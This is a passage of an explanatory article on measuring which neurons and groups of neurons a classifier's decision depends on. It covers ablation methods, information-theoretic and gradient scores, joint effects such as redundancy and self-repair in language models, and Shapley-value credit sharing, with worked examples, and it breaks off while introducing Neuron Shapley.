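# Finding the groups of neurons that a neural network's decision depends on

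## What does it mean to say that a neuron matters to a classifier's decision?

A neural-network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes its answer using many small units called neurons, whose settings are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Research on neuron importance tries to find which neurons a decision depends on. Engineers want to know this so that they can delete neurons the network doesn't need. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, want to know which parts to examine. Most older methods score each neuron separately. A growing number of researchers look for groups of neurons instead, because separate scores can miss effects that neurons have only in combination.

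### From an image to logits

The simplest design is the fully connected network. It takes the image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Every neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant (its bias) and puts the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write the output of neuron j as

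t_j = σ( b_j + Σ_p w_pj · t_p )

where the t_p are the outputs of the previous layer, the w_pj are the weights, b_j is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function. The usual choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation. One of the networks that Amjad and colleagues trained reads handwritten digits: it has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and 10 outputs, one per digit.

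The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The network's decision is the class with the highest logit.

A convolutional network, a common design for images, uses filters in place of all-to-all connections. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its output is a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, treat each map as a single unit, as does much later work. A neuron in a convolutional network is therefore one whole map, also called a channel. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, count 17,216 such neurons in Inception-v3,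 a well-known image classifier.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, fit the same scheme with some adjustment. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has a logit for each. Its layers alternate between attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. An MLP block expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. The neurons are the entries of the longer list, just before the projection down. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these neurons with the MLP block's outputs as units of analysis. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than outputs to account for the model's choice between singular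 and plural verbs. They suspect that individual neurons are meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have two to four billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 such neurons.

### Ablation and the value function

The most direct way to learn whether a neuron affects the output is to ablate it, meaning switch it off, and see what changes. Neuroscientists silence brain cells for the same purpose, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that in an artificial network one can also record exactly how every other neuron responds. Zero ablation sets the neuron's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some set of inputs. In both cases, the neuron's output no longer depends on the current input.

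Researchers use notation from game theory to discuss several neurons at once. Let N be the set of all neurons under study and S any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the network's performance, or its logit for a class, when only the neurons in S are left working. Ghorbani and Zou ablate every neuron outside S without changing the weights, because retraining the network for every S would take far too much computation.

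Take an invented network that tells cats from dogs and has three neurons in its last hidden layer. On one photograph of a cat, their activations h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 3, 2 and 1. The output layer computes

cat logit = 1 + 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃

dog logit = 2 + h₂ + h₃

With all three neurons working, the cat logit is 8 and the dog logit is 5, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Zero ablation gives the following values.

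| Neurons left working (S) | Cat logit, v(S) | Dog logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 5 | cat |
| 1, 2 | 9 | 4 | cat |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | cat |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 5 | dog |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | cat |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | dog |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | dog |
| none | 1 | 2 | dog |

Removing neuron 1 lowers the cat logit by 6 and flips the decision. Removing neuron 3 raises the logit, because that neuron counts against "cat". A table of v for every subset of three neurons has eight entries, but for the 17,216 neurons of Inception-v3 it would have 2 to the power of 17,216, which is too many to compute.

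The replacement value also matters. Suppose neuron 1 has an average activation of 2. Mean ablation then leaves the cat logit at 6, still above the dog logit of 5, so the decision doesn't change. The two methods also give different results in real networks, and which one does more damage varies. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in a convolutional network, so they used zero throughout. Ghorbani and Zou prefer the mean because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive. For transformers, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as harsher because all components write into a common stream, and a sudden zero can push later components into states they do not normally enter.

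Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that the network responds as if it had received a different input, or one unlike anything in its training data. To keep the second effect small, they search for the constant that harms performance least. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, using a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Their components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but for single neurons too, an ablation result means little unless the replacement value is reported with it.

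### Three choices behind a claim of importance

The statement "Neuron 1 matters" also leaves out which inputs the neuron matters on, which measure of the output is used, and which other neurons are considered with it.

A neuron can matter to one image, to one class or to the data as a whole. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place. When they ablated one neuron that responds to beds, overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall change was small because a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points.

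The neurons that matter for a single input can differ even more from those that matter for a whole task. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then looked for neurons that were selected for at least half of the examples. These made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. Yet on four of the six tasks, ablating them clearly hurt accuracy more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

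Whether a neuron matters also depends on how the output is measured. In the cat example, removing neuron 2 lowers the cat logit from 8 to 6, so the neuron matters by that measure. But removing it also lowers the dog logit by 2, so the gap between the two stays at 3, and neither the probabilities nor the accuracy changes. Ghorbani and Zou mostly measure accuracy. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) use the logit of the predicted class. Arora and colleagues use the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong verb form. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measure how far the whole distribution over next tokens shifts. Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to interpret but the least sensitive, because it changes only when a decision flips.

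The last choice is whether to measure the damage from removing a neuron or the performance from keeping it while removing others. Removing neuron 1 lowers the value by v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3}) = 6. Keeping only neuron 1 gives v({1}) = 7, which is 6 more than the value with no neurons. The two figures agree here because the logit is a plain sum of contributions. In a deep network, later layers combine neurons nonlinearly, so the figures can differ. Researchers therefore test groups of neurons both by removing them and by keeping them while removing others.

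### Entropy, mutual information and effect

Some studies look for a statistical link between a neuron's activation and the correct label, without ablating anything. They mainly use entropy and mutual information, both measured in bits.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before one observes it. For a variable T that takes the value t with probability p(t), it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

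A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which a second variable removes:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

where H(T | Y) is the uncertainty about T that remains once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin decides which photograph a network receives, a cat for heads and a dog for tails. A neuron that is active on every cat and on no dog shares 1 bit with the label. If it is right nine times out of ten on each, it shares about 0.53 bits, and if it is active at random it shares none. To apply the formulas to real activations, Amjad and colleagues reduce each neuron to two states, which for a ReLU neuron are active and silent. They found that finer divisions hardly changed the results.

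High entropy alone is no sign of importance. As they note, a neuron may follow some feature of the image that varies a great deal and has nothing to do with the class. Mutual information excludes that case, but it still describes a link and not an effect. Consider a neuron that is active on every cat, while all the weights leading out of it are zero. It shares a full bit with the label, and ablating it changes nothing. The reverse also occurs. A neuron with the same activation on every image has zero entropy, hence zero mutual information with anything, yet setting it to zero can shift the logits on every image and flip decisions. (Mean ablation would leave the network as it was, since the neuron already sits at its mean.)

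### Scores for single neurons

The earliest methods gave each neuron a single score. The crudest score is the size of the neuron's activation, which assumes that an active neuron has some effect. This score doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers a logit, because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. Neuron 3, for example, lowers the logit for "cat", but its activation is still positive.

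Class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the others, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. It measures a statistical link between a neuron's activity and the classes, so Morcos and colleagues checked it against ablation. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, and most of the negative relation came from the early layers. The results were similar when they used mutual information instead of selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective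 neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in another trained image network, ablating selective neurons did less harm than ablating random ones.

Whether a neuron's selectivity predicts its importance depends partly on which classes one measures accuracy on and which neurons one compares. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls after removing a neuron, but found that it predicts well how much accuracy falls on the most affected class. Amjad and colleagues found that in ReLU networks both selectivity and mutual information correlate positively with importance when one ranks the neurons of each layer separately. Both quantities tend to grow with depth, so a ranking across the whole network mixes differences between layers with differences between neurons in the same layer.

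Leave-one-out ablation switches off one neuron at a time and measures the effect directly. The score for neuron i is the resulting drop, v(N) − v(N without i). This requires a separate run of the network for every neuron.

Gradient times activation estimates the same drop with much less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. If that rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, switching the neuron off would lower the output by the gradient multiplied by the activation, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. For neuron 1 the product is 2 × 3 = 6, exactly the drop in the table, because the example is linear. In nonlinear networks the product is an approximation. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all neurons, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language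 Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses the method for that reason in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues applied the absolute value of the score to ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. As a check, they took the 40 top-scoring neurons of one layer on addition problems, which included 17 of the 28 neurons that an earlier study had identified in that layer by other means.

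Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, replaces the single gradient with a sum along a path. One starts from an input without information, such as a black image, and moves in small steps to the actual image. At each step one multiplies the change in the neuron's activation y by the current gradient of the output F with respect to y, and then adds up the products:

conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα, with α running from 0 (black image) to 1 (actual image)

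The path matters when an output levels off. In an example adapted from theirs, a neuron's activation is y = 2x, and the output equals y until y reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1 entirely through this neuron. Conductance is 1 because it includes the stretch before the output levels off. The conductances of all neurons in a layer always add up to the difference between the output for the actual image and the output for the black one.

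Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the top ten filters for each. The correlation with the ablation drop was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation size. They warn that this test favours the gradient score, because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. They also trained small classifiers on only the five best filters by each score. Average accuracy was 69% with conductance, 57% with gradient times activation and 47% with activation size. Finally, they removed each photograph's high-conductance filters cumulatively until the network changed its answer, which took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16.

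## Why can scoring neurons one at a time give the wrong answer?

A single-neuron score describes what one neuron does while all the others stay as they are. Such scores predict the effect of removing several neurons at once only if the neurons' contributions simply add together, as in the cat example. Otherwise, a neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are working, and single-neuron scores can be badly misleading even with only two neurons.

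### Three pairs of neurons

Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on some image, and the next layer combines them into one output, which is v(S) here. An AND combination, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), outputs 1 only if both neurons work. An OR combination, 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), outputs 1 if at least one works. An additive combination is the sum 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
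| v with no neuron working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v with only neuron 1 working | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with only neuron 2 working | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with both working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Damage from removing one neuron | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two single damages | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing both neurons lowers the output by 1 in every column, so as a pair they are equally important in all three cases. In the OR case, leave-one-out ablation scores both neurons at 0, and an engineer who trusted the scores would delete both and lose the whole output. In the AND case, it scores each neuron at 1, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing the pair.

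Faster scores have this problem too. Gradient times activation gives 1 to each AND neuron and 0 to each OR neuron, as leave-one-out does. The OR neurons get 0 because the OR output is flat when both are active. Conductance and the Shapley value, which is a neuron's average contribution over all orders of adding neurons, both give 0.5 to every neuron in all three cases. These scores add up to the correct total, but they don't distinguish the pairs.

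Starting from a damaged network reverses the errors. If both neurons are off and you switch one back on, the output rises by 0 in the AND case, by 1 in the OR case and by 0.5 in the additive case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a method for finding a circuit, a small part of a language model that accounts for its behaviour on one task. The method scores the connections between components in two searches. The first starts from the intact model and replaces activations with those from an altered text. The second starts from the altered text and restores the original activations. A connection that only the first search finds belongs to an AND combination, one that only the second finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find is additive. In the language models tested, OR combinations typically joined backup paths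 for the same function, while AND combinations often joined different functions that the task requires.

Most circuit searches use only the damaging kind. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient-based searches of that kind miss OR connections entirely, while searches that delete connections one after another without restoring them find some. The table shows why. Once neuron 1 is gone, removing neuron 2 causes a drop of 1, so the search keeps neuron 2. If it had started with neuron 2, it would have kept neuron 1. Either way, it reports only one of them.

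### Two meanings of "synergy"

The joint effect of a pair is the part of its effect that the single effects leave out. If D is the damage from a removal, then

joint effect on damage = D(1,2) − D(1) − D(2)

The joint damage minus the sum of the single damages is −1 for AND, +1 for OR and 0 for the additive pair. In information theory, synergy means that the members of a group together supply something none of them supplies alone, as in AND, and redundancy means that several members supply the same thing, as in OR. Joint damage larger than the sum of the single damages is therefore a sign of redundancy. This is easy to get backwards, because "more than the sum of its parts" sounds like synergy.

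The sign also depends on whether one measures the damage from removing neurons from a full network or the performance gained by adding them to an empty one. Measuring the gain gives v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The damage formula contains the same four values with opposite signs.

Some papers use "synergy" and "redundancy" the other way round. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) search for cooperating groups in language models that they had trained further to rank search results. One of their two measures of how well a pair works together is a pairwise ablation score, which they call synergy when positive and redundancy when negative. They describe synergistic neurons as producing information that neither could produce alone, which is the AND meaning. But their formula is the joint effect on damage, so it gives +1 to the OR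 pair and −1 to the AND pair. A group with high "synergy" by this score may therefore consist of neurons that can substitute for one another.

### A pair that is informative only together

Scores based on a statistical link, such as mutual information, can also miss neurons that determine the label only in combination. Suppose two neurons are each active on a random half of the images, independently of each other, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is active (the logical XOR).

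| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 0 | 25% |
| silent | active | 1 | 25% |
| active | silent | 1 | 25% |
| active | active | 0 | 25% |

The label has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the images on which neuron 1 is active have label 1 and half have label 0, so knowing neuron 1 leaves the full bit of uncertainty. Its mutual information with the label is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as is neuron 2's. Together, the two neurons determine the label, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with it. The O-information of the two neurons and the label is −1 bit, and a negative value indicates synergy. Class selectivity also fails, because each neuron's average activation is the same for both labels.

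Ablation does detect this pair. A network that computes XOR from the two neurons is always right, but with either neuron set to zero it is right on only half of the images. Removing both also leaves it right on half, so the damage follows the AND pattern. Mutual information, by contrast, overcounts when two neurons are copies of each other. If both match the label perfectly, each has 1 bit and their scores sum to 2, although the pair has only 1. Leave-one-out could score both copies at zero. Statistical and ablation scores therefore tend to miss different groups, so a low score on both is better evidence that a neuron is unimportant than a low score on either alone, though not proof.

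### What adding up single scores assumes

The simplest way to score a group is to add its members' scores. For three neurons, the full damage is

D(1,2,3) = D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + J(1,2) + J(1,3) + J(2,3) + J(1,2,3)

where each J is the joint effect that remains after one has subtracted everything smaller. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this expansion for sets of any size. Adding up single scores keeps the first three terms and sets every J to zero. A layer of 20 neurons has 20 single terms, 190 pair terms and more than a million terms in all. Measuring even the pairs is out of reach in a large network: Inception-v3 has about 148 million of them.

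Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measured how well summed leave-one-out scores predict the effect of removing groups of filters from ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters. They repeatedly set a random 5% of the filters to zero and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. For each test photograph, they compared the margins after these ablations with the predictions from the summed scores. The average correlation was 0.34.

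They then kept the additive formula but used linear regression to find, for each photograph, the scores whose sums best predicted the results of 100,000 random group ablations. On new random groups, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.65. In a smaller classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed and 0.68 with 15% removed.

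The fitted scores do better because they also count cases in which a neuron's backup is missing, as the OR pair shows. Leave-one-out tests neuron 1 only while neuron 2 is working, so it gives neuron 1 a score of 0. If one instead removes each neuron at random half of the time, neuron 1 sometimes has to produce the output alone, and its fitted score is 0.5. But each neuron still gets only one score, and a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the variation between group ablations. Joint effects explain part of the rest, and error in estimating 22,720 scores from a limited number of runs presumably explains another part.

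### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues deleted growing sets of neurons to see how much networks depend on a few of them. They used a fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. In some training runs they shuffled a fraction of the labels, so that the network could fit those examples only by memorising them. They set neurons to zero in ten random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on true labels.

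Networks trained without shuffled labels also differed in robustness. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five whose accuracy dropped least between training images and new images withstood deletion better than the five whose accuracy dropped most. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914.

Morcos and colleagues also studied networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. They reasoned that a memorising network could withstand dropout by keeping backup neurons that hold the same information, with just enough copies to survive the usual share of losses. They trained MNIST networks with dropout of 10%, 20% and 30%, then deleted neurons at random. The networks lost almost no training accuracy until the share deleted reached the dropout rate used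 in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels failed much faster than those trained on true labels. Copied information would produce this pattern, because a network can lose any one copy but not all of them. Because the deletions were random, the experiment couldn't show which neurons, if any, held the copies.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect of removing neurons in pairs. Their network classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Removing a single one of these neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 percentage points, depending on the neuron. The researchers then looked for images that the network still classified correctly after losing either neuron of a pair, but not after losing both. For one pair, this was true of more than half of all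 images of the digit 6. They interpreted such cases as redundancy. Removing another pair raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, while removing the same two neurons separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

Some low scores in that layer were probably correct. Four of the 20 neurons did little harm when removed, and their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values during training. This suggests that the network didn't use them, even as backups, since training would more likely have changed a backup neuron's weights.

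Accuracy can show an OR pattern, in which either neuron seems to be enough, even when the neurons' contributions to the logits simply add. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 3 and two neurons each contribute 2 to it. Removing one leaves a margin of 1 and the right answer, but removing both leaves −1 and a wrong answer. Each neuron looks dispensable as long as the other remains, although neither duplicates the other and removing both lowers the margin by exactly the sum of their separate effects. The pairs in the digit network may duplicate each other, but showing this would require measuring the margin. The same caution applies to the deletion curves of Morcos and colleagues.

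*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) examines whole populations of neurons rather than pairs. The researchers trained networks of one design, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers before the output, on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. Removing a small share of a layer had little effect, so they removed a random half and repeated this 100 times. The damage varied widely between classes. In the network for Japanese characters, removing filters from the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and only 0.4 on another.

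The researchers looked for what they call functional neuron populations by recording the activations of 17,280 neurons on 9,984 test images, counting each position in a filter's map as a separate neuron. They then used a program called UMAP to place the neurons on a plane so that those with similar activations across the images lay close together. They coloured this map in three ways: by how active each neuron was on one image, by its class selectivity, and by how specifically its removal affected one class. Each colouring showed clusters, but these did not match. The neurons most selective for a class were not always the most active on it, and neither property alone identified the neurons whose removal mattered. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough to describe a neuron's role.

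The neurons in each of these populations behave alike, but that doesn't mean they work together. Meyes and colleagues never removed a population as a unit, so the maps don't show joint effects. They acknowledge that removing one neuron can't show whether it is important by itself or belongs to an important path that the removal has broken.

Redundancy also complicates the dispute over class selectivity. Studies that found little relation between a neuron's selectivity and its importance measured importance by removing one neuron at a time. If other neurons can do the same job as a selective neuron, its score will be low whatever its role. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives redundancy as the reason why selectivity results for single neurons do not carry over to whole networks, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-neuron ablation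 could explain why such studies disagree. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by adding a training term that discouraged selectivity. They found that networks did not need to learn selectivity, though a given trained network may still use it.

### Compensation in language models

Language models provide the most detailed evidence that the rest of a network can mask a component's importance. Most of it concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. When researchers ablate one head, later components often compensate for part of the loss by changing their output, an effect usually called self-repair.

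*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show that ablating a component can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. An early component passes on a signal x, a later component adds a response f, and the output is x + f. In true self-repair, the later component acts as a backup, so f is zero when x is present and takes over its value when x is missing. In erasure, the later component always cancels the signal (f = −x), so the output is zero with or without the early component.

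Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation across several model families and sizes, on ordinary text and not only on special tasks. It was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the model's internal signal before the logits are computed. When a component is removed, the scaling factor changes, and the remaining contributions can grow. The other is a small set of neurons that normally counteract part of an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed.

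The best-documented backups are in GPT-2-small. The model favours "Mary" as the next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write the correct name. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three changes the margin between the correct and the competing name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This is the same OR pattern, measured with a margin that, unlike accuracy, has no threshold.

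Gong and colleagues also prove that scoring components one at a time cannot solve the problem in general. They construct a model with a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component that have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, namely zero. Any score that depends only on these quantities must rate the two equally. But once the main component is gone, removing the backup changes the output, while removing the useless component still does not.

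Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate twice:

growth = size of the candidate's effect with the main set removed − size of its effect with the main set present

For the two-neuron cases, with neuron 1 as the main set, the growth for neuron 2 is positive for OR, negative for AND and zero for the additive pair. The method needs only two measurements per candidate, but it captures the combined joint effects of all orders between that candidate and the removed set. On the name task, the researchers tested how well it ranked the eight backups above the other heads, out of 141 heads in total. They measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation reached 0.603, the best score from the intact model reached 0.665, and conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. When the researchers instead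 removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage their removal does.

To use the method, someone must already know the main set. Its ranking also has false positives near the top, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of a list, was 0.557.

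*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the idea that backups switch on. The researchers studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers turned down the signal from these core neurons in steps instead of deleting them, going from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value for the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the correct verdict.

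A component that switches on should stay level for a while and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line in most cases:

contribution = own baseline + γ · λ

where λ is the strength of the core signal (+1 when normal, 0 at the midpoint, −1 when reversed) and γ is a fixed number for each component. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative. These 52 are counterweights: the stronger the core signal, the more they push against it. One neuron in Google's Gemma model contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +3.9 once the researchers had weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On this account, ablation releases an opposition that was there before.

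Suppose a core neuron adds 1 to the margin and a counterweight takes away 40% of that, leaving 0.6. Removing the core lowers the margin by 0.6, since the counterweight then has nothing to reduce. Removing the counterweight raises the margin by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The separate drops sum to 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4), while the joint drop is 0.6, and an excess like this would normally suggest that the neurons are redundant. But the counterweight can't replace the core, because the margin is zero when only the counterweight is working. A joint drop larger than the sum can therefore come from cancellation as well as redundancy, and telling them apart requires the separate values, including the margin with each neuron kept alone.

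Both mechanisms may operate in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows the language model Pythia-410M as ten of its retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, are lost one at a time. With each loss, the backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copied words did so less, until almost no suppression remained. Ahmad and colleagues have stronger evidence on the shape of the response, but they chose their 81 components because the weights linked them to words for true and false, so the share of counterweights among them may not hold elsewhere. They also tested GPT-2-small on the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The documented backups in that model do change in importance when the name movers are gone, but researchers still dispute whether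 those backups are normally dormant or partly held back by a signal they already oppose.

### Where single scores are adequate

A large leave-one-out drop is sound evidence that the network, as it stands, needs that neuron on the inputs tested, because backups can hide a neuron's importance but can't produce a large drop. One example is the bed neuron that Zhou and colleagues removed, which the network needed for photographs of youth hostels. In the truth-judging task, a single neuron in Llama-3-8B carried 52.7% of the total effect, so finding the main contributor didn't require searching for a group. A low score is much weaker evidence that a neuron is unimportant, because it is equally consistent with a useless neuron and one with good backups.

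Single scores are exact where contributions add up, as they do between the last hidden layer and the logits. In earlier layers, they can still be good enough for choosing a few neurons to remove, especially if they come from group ablations. Shah and colleagues used their fitted scores to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters whose removal cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. Removing three filters corrected a mistake on another photograph.

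To check a claim about a group, one can ablate the whole group in one further run and compare the damage with the sum of the single scores. A clear difference proves that joint effects exist. Agreement does not rule them out, because opposite joint effects can offset each other. For example, if a group consists of one AND pair and one OR pair, whose outputs the network adds, the single damages are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and removing all four neurons does a damage of 2, which equals their sum.

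## How does game theory share credit among neurons and measure their interactions?

A main question in cooperative game theory is how to divide a payoff that players earn as a group when some players are useful only together and others can replace one another. The same difficulty arises when scoring single neurons. To apply the theory, researchers treat neurons as players and v(S) as the payoff that the set S earns with all other neurons ablated. From v they compute the Shapley value, which divides credit among single neurons, and two measures of joint effects, the Harsanyi dividend and the Shapley interaction index.

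### The Shapley value

Imagine a network with all its neurons ablated. You switch them back on one at a time in a random order, and each neuron changes the payoff by some amount when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Many orders put the same set S ahead of neuron i, so one can also write the average as a sum over sets:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

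where S runs over all sets that do not contain i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and n is the number of neurons in total. The weights give every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. Leave-one-out ablation uses only one term of this sum, the one in which S contains all the other neurons.

Suppose a network with three neurons outputs 1 if neuron 1 and at least one of neurons 2 and 3 work, and 0 otherwise. In each of the six possible orders of adding the neurons, one neuron changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets the credit.

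| Order of switching on | Neuron that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for neuron 1 and 1/6 each for neurons 2 and 3. Leave-one-out ablation gives 1, 0 and 0, because neurons 2 and 3 can each substitute for the other.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only one rule for sharing credit, now called the Shapley value, has four particular properties. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) and several other recent papers give these properties as their reason for using it. First, the values of all neurons add up to v(N) − v(none), the payoff with every neuron working minus the payoff with none working. This is called efficiency. Second, a neuron that never changes the payoff, whichever others are working, gets zero. Third, two neurons get equal values if swapping one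 for the other never changes the payoff of any set. Fourth, if a payoff is the sum of two others, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two. This is called additivity, and Ghorbani and Zou note that it could help several hospitals that are not allowed to share their test data, because each could compute neuron values locally and someone else could then add them up.

The neurons' Shapley values depend on the payoff. In the network that tells cats from dogs, if the payoff is the cat logit, the three neurons have values of 6, 2 and −1. These add up to 7, the difference between the logit with all neurons working (8) and with none working (1). If the payoff is 1 when the decision is "cat" and 0 when it is "dog", the values are 1, 0 and 0, because the decision is "cat" exactly when neuron 1 works.

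The four properties concern how to divide a total fairly. They do not guarantee that the values predict the effect of removing a particular group. In the three-neuron example, the values of neurons 2 and 3 add up to 1/3, but removing both eliminates the whole output.

### How Neuron Shapley estimates the values

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, too many for anyone to compute their exact Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, Neuron Shapley, estimates these values from random samples and saves time in two other ways.

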